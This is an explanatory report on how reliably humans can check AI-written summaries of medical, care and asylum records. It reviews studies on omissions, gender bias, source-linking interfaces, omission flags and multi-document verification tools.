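At the time of the evaluation, ChatEHR did not link its statements to the record. The developers were planning to add citations that would link each fact to its exact location in the record. In the meantime, a training video told users to verify the output before relying on it.

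### Omissions in discharge summaries

Another Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in the hospital. epocrates, a medical information service, reports that the tool checked its drafts for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week trial with 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit. The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

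One would expect this pattern from a tool that checks and links its own statements, because an omission leaves no statement to check. But the trial did not test a version without those features, so it cannot show that they kept the hallucinations low.

The doctors judged that 88 of the summaries could not have caused harm, even unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A later doctor could have thought that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers saw no risk in the same summary. The second reviews of ACS summaries showed similar disagreement about how much an error mattered.

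The doctors in the trial were summarizing their own patients, so they had a fair chance of noticing omissions. One of them, April Liang, found the tool most helpful for complex patients she had met shortly before discharge. In one case, it highlighted an anemia she had not been fully aware of. But she would also find it hardest to notice omissions in these patients' summaries.

The trial also gives a reason for caution about the time savings in the ACS pilot. Doctors believed MedAgentBrief saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. According to Stanford University, the researchers' explanation is that revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. In the ACS pilot, Home Office caseworkers logged their own times for each case, which is more reliable than a general impression but less reliable than a computer's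 record.

Stanford turned off MedAgentBrief in April 2026 to replace it with a similar tool from its record system's supplier. The trial's error rates do not apply to the replacement, which needs its own evaluation.

### The same case notes with the gender changed

A summary can also mislead through emphasis and tone, which are hard to count as errors because every sentence may be correct. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, addressed this by having models summarize the same case twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

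The records came from a London council and described the needs of older people receiving care between 2010 and 2020. Social workers had written a short "pen portrait" of each person. Rickman used portraits of 200 to 500 words and excluded those that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were changed, such as accounts of domestic violence or a mastectomy. The language model Llama 3 then rewrote each portrait with the gender changed. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from words like "man" and "woman", the same number of words in each sentence, which left 617 pairs.

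Four models each summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries in total. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were released in 2024. Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both released in 2019, served as a baseline.

The test of fairness was whether a change of gender alone would change the output. In simplified form, a fair model satisfies:

> P(summary | record, woman) = P(summary | record, man)

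The formula uses probabilities because a model may word its summary of the same record differently each time. Since nobody can list every possible summary, Rickman compared summaries by their sentiment, how often they mentioned themes such as physical health, and how often they used particular words.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of the measures. Gemma showed the most. It used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. Some individual words differed much more:

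| Word in Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by referring to the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him ("Mr Smith has care needs").

In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the same record with a woman's name, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, it wrote that the man went to the hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while it described the woman as having "subsequent health complications".

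The differences between Gemma's summaries about men and women came mainly from omissions in the summaries about women, not from illnesses invented for the men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary mentioned a diagnosis that was not in the original. Gemma would have had an excellent score on a test that counted only unsupported diagnoses.

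The older models more often selected different facts for men and women. For one record, T5's summary for the man included "He is fine," while its summary for the woman described her as dishevelled and her clothes as dirty. BART's summary for one woman included that she continued to make "unwise decisions about her care needs", which its summary for the man omitted.

### Bias that a single file cannot show

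Suppose a care manager reads in a summary that Mrs Smith is independent despite her limitations, then checks the file, which records that she washes and dresses herself, walks with difficulty and has no carers. The manager may wish the summary had included the last two points, but every summary leaves things out, and calling Mrs Smith independent is defensible. The manager has no way of knowing that the model would have described a man with the same record as having poor mobility and no care.

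Even with both versions of the summary, she could not tell whether the model was biased. Bias in this sense is a pattern across many files, and any one pair might differ by chance because the model's wording varies from one run to the next.

In Rickman's data, "complex" appeared in roughly 4.5% of Gemma's summaries about men and 2.8% of those about women, assuming no summary used it twice. A manager checking her own files would need about 2,000 summaries for each gender to have a good chance of telling that difference from luck. Even then, she would not know the cause, because the men might have had more complicated illnesses. The gender-swapped records avoid this problem because each pair describes the same needs.

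Having the source on screen would still help with Mrs Smith's own case, because a manager who read the file would learn about her poor mobility and could take it into account. But whoever buys or runs the tool has to find the pattern. Rickman argues that regulators who want fair algorithms should require organizations to measure bias in models for long-term care, and has published the code for doing so.

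The Home Office could use the same method for ACS, since a swap test can run on existing transcripts without more caseworkers. An applicant's gender or religion is often the reason for the persecution, so the department would have to leave out such claims when testing that characteristic, as Rickman did with accounts of domestic violence.

Rickman used small versions of Gemma and Llama 3 that could run on a single consumer graphics card and are now more than two years behind current models. The difference found in Gemma might be absent from a newer version, and one might appear in a newer Llama. Rickman also cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized material from Wikipedia, so a model that does well on one kind of text may not do well on another.

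*Sex and gender in digital mental health* sensibly concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. But it says that Gemma described women's cognitive decline and fracture risk as "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". Rickman's published examples from Gemma include nothing like this, and Gemma used more mental health words for men than for women. BART was the only model that used "emotional" significantly more often for women, but it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

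The records were also limited to one part of London, and the longest was 500 words, while a full care record can span decades. The average differences were small, although the published pairs are striking. Word counts can also miss subtler kinds of framing.

Nobody made a decision using the summaries, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Councils allocate care according to need, so softer descriptions could plausibly lead to less care for women. An assessor who visits Mrs Smith may see how badly she walks, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a visit to cancel the effect completely. A direct test would randomly give care managers one version or the other and compare the hours of care they approved.

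## An experiment with summaries linked phrase by phrase to the source

The doctors who counted errors for Asgari and colleagues used a screen that matched sentences in the note with sentences in the transcript, but nobody measured how much the matching helped them. In 2024, Kambhamettu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested how much such links help readers of GPT-4's summaries of medical notes. In their design, which they call "traceable text", a reader can trace each phrase of the summary to a passage in the source.

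### What the reader sees

When the side-by-side page opens, the software colors the summary's claims light blue, and these usually cover nearly all of the text. Pointing to a claim turns it and the matching source passage a darker blue. In one example, pointing to "apart from an abnormal heart sound" highlights the shorthand "rubs II/VI SEM at apex radiating to axilla" in the doctor's note, which few patients would have recognized as the same finding.

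The backlinks from source to summary stay hidden at first so people can read the source normally. They appear one at a time when the reader points to a passage, or all at once when the reader holds the Option key.

The researchers expected a hallucinated phrase, one with no basis in the source, either to get no link and stay uncolored or to link to the closest related passage, which could contradict it. The missing color is probably the weaker cue, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. A true phrase can also stay uncolored if the software fails to find its link.

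### How software makes the links

GPT-4 produces the summary and its links in response to three prompts. The first is an instruction to write a short, plain-language summary focused on what would matter to a non-expert. The second is to split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and the third is to match each claim to a passage in the source.

The model matches phrases to passages after it has written the summary, so the links do not record what it relied on while writing. A reviewer can still use them, because she only needs to know whether the transcript supports "beaten", and any passage that settles the question will do. But the model may link a phrase it made up to a passage that looks plausible.

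Other developers use a method that takes less computation. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, by Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, describes a tool that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then links each summary sentence to the source sentence with the most similar numbers. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, the software classes the summary sentence as verified.

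But two sentences can be similar and still disagree. "They beat me" and "They did not beat me" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so they might well score above 0.70. Allowing only one link per sentence adds to the problem. In the invented interview, the summary sentence "He was detained for three days in March and beaten" combines two of the applicant's statements. The tool would probably highlight "I was held for three days in March", which confirms most of the sentence, and not the denial that follows it. The 46 clinicians who tried the tool gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but Parambath and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians caught errors. Two of the three authors work for the tool's vendor.

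*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study of eight people, who found long supporting passages hard to interpret. When a passage did not contain enough to check an answer, they often went back to searching the document for keywords.

### The test with 20 patients and other readers

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them through a patient and family advisory council. The median age was 60. One person did not finish, which left 20 in the analysis.

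After a tutorial, each participant answered eight questions, each about a different note. For four of the notes, the summary contained a real GPT-4 hallucination. For the other four, two doctors had checked and corrected the summary and its links, and the researchers told participants so. Each participant had the links for two of the four questions in each group. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant chose exactly the right ones, so a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

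| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 70% (28 of 40) |
| Average time, summaries with hallucinations | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Correct answers, verified summaries | 75% (30 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |

The improvement on summaries with hallucinations was far too large to be due to chance. The difference on verified summaries was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. With the links, participants were faster on both kinds of summary.

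Participants' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between the two screens. On the faulty summaries, people without links got seven out of eight answers wrong, yet felt about as sure of their answers as people with links did. This is a reason to give little weight to the impression of some caseworkers in the Home Office pilot that summaries had not influenced their decisions.

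### Two texts without links

The 12.5% is probably the most important result for anyone who plans to put the source beside the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues do not show the comparison screen, but they describe the tasks as questions about source texts and accompanying summaries, with traceable text available for half of the tasks. The comparison screen therefore almost certainly showed the same two texts without the links. If so, people who had the source in front of them still gave the wrong answer in 35 of 40 cases.

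They had enough time to read the source note. A typical note had 300 words and a typical summary 150, and most people can read 450 words of ordinary prose in under three minutes. They may have found an answer in the readable summary and seen no reason to doubt it, or they may have looked at the note and not understood the shorthand. The second explanation would apply less to asylum caseworkers, because interview transcripts are mostly in everyday language. The study cannot separate the two explanations. It also had no group that saw only the summary, so it cannot show whether having the source on screen helped.

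A doctor would be better than these participants at finding a mention of a heart murmur in a colleague's note, so links would probably add less for professionals reading familiar material. But the notes were less than a page long. Links could save a caseworker much more time in a 50-page transcript, where finding a passage is slow. A longer text also gives the software more chances to link to the wrong passage.

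The questions probably made the links look more useful than they would be in a real case. The researchers designed the questions so that answering correctly required noticing and resolving a disagreement between the summary and the source. Participants could therefore tell from each question roughly where to look. A caseworker would have no such question and would have to decide for herself to point at "beaten". The result is also based on only four faulty summaries, and four others might have produced a much smaller gap.

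Participants then used the links to read one of their own medical notes. Twenty of them agreed they would use the screen for this in future, and one found an error in the doctor's original note. But two wanted to understand passages that the summary did not cover, and the links were no help with those.

### How a wrong link can reassure

Doctors checked 159 of the links, from ten notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct and 12 wrong. The other 18 matched only loosely. In one of these, "sore throat and cough" was linked to "rhinopharyngitis", an inflammation of the nose and throat that often, but not always, causes both symptoms. On average, each summary had about one wrong link and two loose ones.

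Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations in the summary, because no passage can support a false claim. Such a link can still be useful if it exposes the mistake, for example by linking "beaten" to the applicant's denial.

A link does more harm when it leads to a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't show whether the claim is true. Suppose "beaten" linked to "I was held for three days in March". The caseworker would see a genuine quotation about the detention and might assume the software had confirmed the beating as well. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that incorrect links could make readers overestimate how accurate a claim is.

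A link can also highlight too little of the source or start in the wrong place. The full line in the heart example is "S1, S2 without gallops, rubs II/VI SEM", which most likely means that the doctor heard a murmur but no gallops or rubs, two other abnormal sounds. The highlight starts at "rubs", cutting it off from "without". This is harmless in a note where the murmur is real, but in an asylum interview, a highlight that started at "beat me then" would hide the denial before those words.

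Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested whether highlights can falsely reassure people. They had language models mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in their own answers, and showed these as colored highlights. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions as right or wrong, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw only answers with highlights, and the others saw only answers without them.

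| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues still expect highlights to improve accuracy overall, because models are right more often than wrong. By their figures, highlights increase the total number of correct judgments when more than about three-quarters of the answers are right.

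But that total counts false alarms and missed errors equally. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, reviewers with highlights would raise about 51 fewer false alarms but miss about 17 more wrong answers. In an asylum office, a missed error could contribute to a refusal, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to check against the transcript.

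This seems to conflict with the result from Pennsylvania, where links made people much better at dealing with errors. One likely reason is that the mistakes were in different places. The Pennsylvania questions were about the hallucinated content, and the link could lead to the passage that showed the error. In an arithmetic answer, every highlighted number can match the question while the mistake is in the reasoning between them, and the matching colors then make the answer look as if it has been checked. A summary could mislead in the same way if "three days", "March" and "June" all matched the transcript and the reader stopped checking before she reached "killed".

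The results of a later study with the same first author are closer to the 2024 result. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5.1 to find source passages for each claim in an AI answer and label them as supporting or contradicting it. Fifteen graduate and medical students reviewed one claim with these labeled passages and another with a chatbot that answered questions about the sources. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who did not know which display had been used for each claim gave the rewritten claims higher scores with the labeled passages than with the chatbot, both for factual correctness (4.13 against 3.07) and for faithfulness to the evidence (4.00 against 2.87).

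Labels of this kind should reduce false reassurance, because "They did not beat me then" would appear in red as a contradiction. However, only one person graded the claims, and the students knew they had to check the evidence for one particular sentence.

### The invented interview on a linked screen

Suppose a caseworker opens the invented interview on the Pennsylvania screen, and the software links each phrase to the best passage.

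| Phrase in the summary | Passage the link highlights | What she can notice |
|---|---|---|
| "detained for three days in March" | "I was held for three days in March" | A small change of tone |
| "beaten" | "They did not beat me then" | A contradiction |
| "His brother was killed" | "my brother was shot" | An unsupported addition |
| "in June" | "In June" | A match |

She can hardly miss the contradiction once she points at "beaten". "Killed" takes more care, because the linked passage does not openly contradict it.

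Nothing in the summary links to the applicant's explanation about May, so the caseworker could point to every word of the summary without highlighting that explanation. The link from "in June" would even reassure her, since June is correct. If she had the earlier form with "May" on it, she would have confirmed half of an apparent inconsistency without seeing the explanation.

Links from a summary to its source help readers catch distortions because the distorted phrase can be linked to the original passage. An omission leaves no phrase to link from, so even perfect links would not point to it. At best, the reader notices the missing sentence because it is next to a highlighted passage. In this example, it comes right after the sentence about the shooting, but in a real interview the applicant might correct the date 20 pages later.

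### Highlighting what the summary left out

The Option key works in the opposite direction. In the invented interview, it would highlight nearly everything except the sentence about May and perhaps the words "the same men came to my house", making both omissions easy to see.

In a long transcript, nearly all the text would be unhighlighted. If the summary covered a tenth of a 50-page interview, the caseworker would still have about 45 pages without highlights. To be useful at that length, the software has to identify which of the sentences left out of the summary matter.

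Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that does this for medical summaries. GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence for its importance and for whether the summary covers it. The system flags a sentence if both ratings pass a cutoff:

> Flag a sentence if importance ≥ τ and likelihood of being missing ≥ γ

The researchers set the cutoffs τ and γ using practice documents in which GPT-5 had labeled the omissions, with a human-written summary as its guide to what should be included. The system chooses cutoffs that should leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average, while flagging as little text as possible. This requires at least 19 practice documents.

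The method works best on short texts. It flagged 29% of the source in doctor-patient conversations, which averaged 52 sentences, and 62% to 72% in the three collections of longer documents. At that higher rate, a caseworker with a 50-page transcript would still have to read more than 30 pages. Because the 15% limit is an average, the system also failed to flag at least one omission in 56% to 94% of long documents, depending on the collection.

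Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important content that the summary had left out, and corrected the summary. Without the flags, they found only 50.4% of the labeled omissions in an average of 11.4 minutes, even though they knew to look for them. One clinician found 70% and another only 20%.

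With the flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software had marked rose to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. That figure includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinician did not highlight. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance. They highlighted about half of the sentences that the software had flagged.

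By GPT-5's labels, only 17.7% of the flagged sentences were true omissions, so most flags were also false alarms. The clinicians' own highlights did slightly worse, at 15.2%, so the labels may be too narrow. GPT-5 labeled importance based on a single human summary, and another doctor might reasonably have included more. The three clinicians were also co-authors of the study, so it needs repeating with people who did not help build the system.

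Importance would be harder to judge in an asylum version. The sentence about May is clearly missing from the summary, but a model given the interview without the earlier form might classify it as trivial. The Home Office could instruct the model to treat corrections and explanations of inconsistencies as important, or give it both documents. A much simpler program could search the text that the summary does not cover for phrases such as "I first said" or "I was confused", which would catch this omission but miss many others.

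*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way of showing omissions. Its screen uses red cards to list relevant claims from the source that an AI answer left out, and a bar to show how much of the relevant material the answer includes. The study compared this screen with one that only linked sentences to source text. On each screen, 26 researchers at NASA edited a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration.

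The red cards lowered participants' average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But participants kept about as much of the draft as they had on the simpler screen, with an average similarity to the original of 0.75 compared with 0.73. They also found the new screen harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it may have taken attention away from the editing, when each task was meant to take about 20 minutes.

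This result is a reason to avoid cluttered screens, but it does not show that lists of omissions are useless. The researchers measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes made the draft more accurate. A caseworker who added "he first said May because he confused the months" would barely affect that measure, even though she would have filled the most serious gap in the summary.

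### What it costs to have experts check the links

An organization could avoid relying on the software by having an expert correct every summary and link before a reviewer sees them. Kambhamettu and colleagues had two doctors do this for the verified part of their study. Checking one note and its summary typically took 10 to 25 minutes, which cost about $10 to $25 at the doctors' rate of $60 an hour. The method probably added to that time, since the doctors worked through comments in Word documents and had to propose corrections as well as find errors.

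Expert checking would take much longer for asylum interviews. If the time rose in proportion to the length of the source, a 10,000-word transcript would take between about five and a half and 14 hours. The actual time would probably be lower, because the summary of a long interview is relatively short and has fewer claims to check per page of transcript. But an expert who was also looking for omissions would have to read the whole transcript. In the Home Office pilot, a summary saved a caseworker only 23 minutes per transcript. An expert who read the transcript once and then checked each link would almost certainly spend more time than the caseworker saved.

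Checking only the links would be quicker, but it would not reveal that the explanation of the date is missing, for the same reason that the links themselves do not. Full validation makes more sense for the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country than for interviews, because hundreds of caseworkers could rely on a summary that an expert had checked once.

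## Checking a summary of many documents

An asylum file may hold an interview transcript, an earlier form, medical letters, witness statements and notes on the applicant's country. Court files can be far longer. Dou and colleagues describe one closed lawsuit whose 14 documents are together about as long as five novels. A panel beside the summary can show only one document at a time, so a reviewer who doubts a sentence in the summary first has to work out which document to open.

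A model can also go wrong in more ways when it summarizes a collection. The best model that Dou and colleagues tested scored about 10% lower on cases of 512,000 tokens than on cases of 32,000. The order of the documents can also affect the summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites research in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favor whichever group came first. Summaries of case files might similarly favor official forms if these always come before the applicant's own evidence.

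In July 2026, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Virginia Tech, presented Summary Verification Space (SVS), a screen designed for checking a summary of many documents. It shows the summary in a panel and the source documents as cards spread over a large canvas, with lines joining summary sentences to documents. The US Department of Defense partly funded the work, and two of its staff are co-authors.

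### How the software labels each claim

SVS first divides the summary and the documents into sentences. GPT-5.1 then splits each summary sentence into claims that a reader could check one at a time. Its instructions are to keep attributions and hedges, so "he says he was detained" should not become "he was detained".

For each claim, the software looks through all the documents for sentences that might bear on it. It keeps a sentence if it is close enough in meaning to the claim, or if the two share enough words:

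> Word overlap = words of the claim that also appear in the source sentence ÷ all words of the claim

The claim "He was beaten in March", from the invented interview, shares three of its five words (60%) with "I was held for three days in March". It shares none with the applicant's denial, "They did not beat me then", if the software counts words exactly as written. The denial would therefore have to qualify on meaning alone.

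GPT-5.1 then reads the claim with the sentences that the search kept and assigns one of three labels. "Supports" means that the evidence, taken together, establishes the claim. "Contradicts" means that at least one material part of the claim is false, and "insufficient evidence" covers everything else. In the invented case, "beaten" should be labeled "contradicts". But if the search had missed the denial, the model would probably have chosen "insufficient evidence", and the caseworker would not learn that the applicant had said the opposite.

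The label also depends on how finely the software splits the sentence. Xu and colleagues give the example of a summary of eight news reports about Hurricane Harvey. One claim, about the storm's rapid strengthening over warm water, was supported. Another had the storm reaching Texas "as a Category 5 storm with 130 mph winds", and the label was "contradicts" because the reports put it in Category 4. That claim still contains two facts, and the label does not tell the reader whether the wind speed was wrong as well. (It was probably right, since 130 mph is a Category 4 wind.)

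The opposite mistake is more dangerous. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. Allowing only one link per sentence carries the same risk. Splitting statements too finely can remove context, as it did when GPT-4 wrote medical notes from short facts. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) also has a separate category for cases where evidence appears to support a claim but something else defeats it, and its own checker does not solve this problem. In a large file, a neighbor's statement might support "his brother was killed" while a hospital letter that the search missed records that the brother went home in July.

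Simple splitting errors seem to be rare, at least in tidy text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Medical prose is harder to split. In *VeriFact* (2025), Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of a sentence listing several tests and the illnesses they had ruled out. The model paired a test with the wrong illness, claiming that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes.

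VeriFact, which Stanford's researchers adapted to check ChatEHR's summaries, works much like the SVS pipeline. Chung and colleagues compared its labels with those of clinicians on the hospital records of 100 patients. For claims from AI-written summaries, the best version agreed with the clinicians' settled verdict 88.8% of the time, and individual clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time. But most of the claims were supported, and supported claims are easier to judge. When at least one of three clinicians had marked a claim "not supported", agreement among them was only 34%.

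The checker was also poor at telling its two negative labels apart. Where clinicians had chosen "not addressed", it tended to choose "not supported", which covers contradictions and partial support. The difference matters to an asylum caseworker because a contradicted claim is wrong, while an unaddressed one may only need a question to the applicant. The labels improved as the software retrieved more facts for each claim, and were still improving at 50 facts, the most the researchers' computers could handle.

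SVS uses a newer model than the Llama 3.1 in VeriFact, so its labels may be better, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are. They argue that the user can check each label because the screen shows the model's reason and the passages it relied on. This check does not reveal relevant passages that the search missed.

### Arranging documents by the summary

SVS offers two ways to arrange the cards. In the summary-guided layout, a document's horizontal place depends on its single strongest match, meaning the highest similarity between any of its sentences and any sentence of the summary. The documents with the strongest matches go nearest the summary. The vertical place depends on which part of the summary the document matches:

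> Average position = sum of (sentence number × similarity) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose the summary of the invented applicant's file has three sentences, on the March detention, the brother, and the journey to the UK. A neighbor's statement has similarity scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 with these sentences. Its average position, weighted by similarity, is (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0) ÷ 1.0 = 1.1, so it appears near the top, level with the first sentence.

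| Document | Similarity to sentences 1, 2 and 3 | Strongest match | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor's statement | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Interview transcript | 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Hospital letter about the brother | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Plane ticket | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The transcript and the hospital letter get the same average, although the letter is about the second sentence and the transcript matches the first and third more closely. A document that covers the whole story gets a middling average.

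The software also uses these numbers only to order the documents, which it then spaces evenly. If the four averages had been 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the cards would still run from the top of the canvas to the bottom. Xu and colleagues expect the layout to help users notice parts of the summary with little support, but equal spacing makes this harder. The colored lines between sentences and documents are a better guide.

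As with similarity-based links, a close match can still contradict the summary. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) both report that this kind of software handles negation badly. The weakness is partly useful in this layout, because a document that contradicts the summary will usually appear close to it, where the reviewer will look, and the colors can then show the contradiction.

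Ranking each document by its single strongest match to a summary sentence is sensible for the same reason. Suppose the summary says "His brother was killed in June", and page 30 of a routine housing file records that the applicant's brother visited him in July. The two sentences are similar enough that the file may rank highly, whereas averaging over the whole document would hide the match.

The layout fails when the decisive sentence resembles nothing in the summary. For example, a letter from the applicant's employer might be mostly about wages, with one line at the end saying that the same men came to the shop in August and asked for the applicant. If the summary mentions neither the men nor the shop, the letter goes to the far side of the canvas with the documents that seem to matter least. The reviewer then sees the letter last because the summary left out the visit. SVS also folds away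 passages inside each card that it does not classify as relevant, so the explanation about May could be hidden even in a transcript at the front.

Spelling can also lower a document's ranking. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested older search models that compare texts by meaning, and found that they favored short documents, early mentions and exact wording. When several of these biases combined, the models chose the document containing the answer over a decoy less than 10% of the time. SVS compares single sentences, which should make length and position matter less, but exact wording could still matter. In one search, the model failed to match "Esteban Gomez" with "Estevao Gomes". Asylum files contain many names that officials have spelled in different ways.

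### Arranging documents by topic

The source-guided layout starts from the documents instead. Software represents each whole document as a list of numbers, then uses a method called UMAP to place the documents on a two-dimensional map, with those on similar subjects close together. Each summary sentence appears as a dot among the documents it most resembles. A cluster of documents with no dot nearby may cover a topic that the summary left out.

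Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with 60 news articles, half on business and half on science. The dots gathered around articles on global infrastructure, while a cluster of 26 articles on dark matter and a type of jet engine had none. A reader could see at once that the summary left out a large part of the collection, an omission that would be hard to find by following the summary's links.

The distances can mislead, however. A sentence's dot sits at the weighted average of its documents' positions, so a sentence that draws equally on clusters at 0 and 10 gets a dot at 5, far from both. A cluster can therefore look neglected even when the summary covers it well. UMAP is also unreliable for long distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes repeated warnings against reading the gaps between clusters as real differences, and finds that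 people commonly do it anyway. A cluster with no dots nearby is only a reason to open a few of its documents.

The map is also too coarse to show most of the omissions in this report's earlier cases. One line in an employer's letter barely changes the numbers for the whole letter, so the letter's card would stay among the other papers about work. Real case files also differ from the demonstration because nearly every document concerns the same person. The clusters might only separate forms from medical letters and bank statements, and a summary could reasonably leave out the bank statements. The map seems more promising for a large, mixed file, such as a care record whose summary omits ten years of notes on one illness.

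### The test with 18 people

Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through a university mailing list to compare the two layouts with an ordinary list of documents. The list was a fairly strong baseline because it had the same summary panel, labels and highlighted evidence, and it moved the best-matching documents to the top when a participant selected a summary sentence. Each participant completed ten tasks on each of the three screens, with a different collection of 60 news articles for each screen.

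| Average per participant | List | Source-guided | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Time for all tasks, in minutes | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Rated mental demand | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| Rated physical demand | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.83 |

Both layouts clearly improved accuracy and reduced the workload. The summary-guided layout was also clearly faster than the list, but the time saved with the source-guided layout could be due to chance.

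More than half of the gain in accuracy came from two tasks, naming the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents discussed one of them. The layouts raised the share of correct answers on these tasks by 56 to 78 percentage points. But a person could do both tasks without reading the summary. Each collection also mixed two unrelated subjects, such as crime and sport, which suits a display that groups documents by subject. On the other eight tasks together, people took more than a minute and a half longer with the source-guided layout than with the list.

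The summary-guided layout also improved people's accuracy in picking the documents most relevant to the summary by 33 points, and the least relevant by 28. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they set the correct answers. If they used the similarity scores that arrange the cards, these tasks measured how easily people could read the layout, and choosing a document that was relevant for another reason would have counted as a wrong answer.

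The three tasks closest to a caseworker's job showed little benefit. Participants had to find the documents behind a summary sentence, a claim that the sources contradicted, and a claim that had no evidence either way. With the source-guided layout, about three more of the 18 people found the contradicted claim, but with so many comparisons, a difference of that size can easily arise by chance. With the summary-guided layout, people were more confident about which documents lay behind a sentence, but not measurably more accurate. Xu and colleagues write in their discussion that SVS beat the list at checking consistency, but these results hardly support that claim.

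One likely reason is that all three screens displayed the labels. A participant looking for the contradicted claim could find the one marked "contradicts", wherever the cards were. The study therefore does not show whether people would notice a wrong label or defer to it. It also had no task that asked participants to find a particular fact the summary had left out.

### Numbered citations beside a list of sources

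Most people who read a stack of documents with AI use a simpler interface. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM put citations in the text and list the sources in a side panel. According to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, pointing to a citation shows the quoted passage, and selecting it opens the document at that passage. Users can also untick sources to exclude them, which is convenient but is another way for evidence to be left out of a summary.

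A caseworker who doubted the word "beaten" could reach the source passage in seconds, which ACS users in the 2024 pilot could not do. But she would have to doubt the word already, because the citations after "beaten" and "March" look the same. The labels in SVS give her a reason to check one before the other, if the labels are correct.

Text with citations may also contain fewer errors, though the evidence is thin. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three tools questions about up to 300 documents on the US dispute over TikTok. They found unsupported statements in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM and in 40% of the answers from each of ChatGPT and Gemini. The study covered only 40 answers, so the difference could be due to chance. One person judged every answer, and the published counts for ChatGPT and Gemini do not match the number of questions each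 received.

The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they stated someone's opinion as fact, as when a senator's view at a hearing became a statement about TikTok's dangers. In a case file, a summary could similarly present an official's suspicion about an applicant as part of his history. The citation would lead to the right page, where the error would be obvious to anyone who read it.

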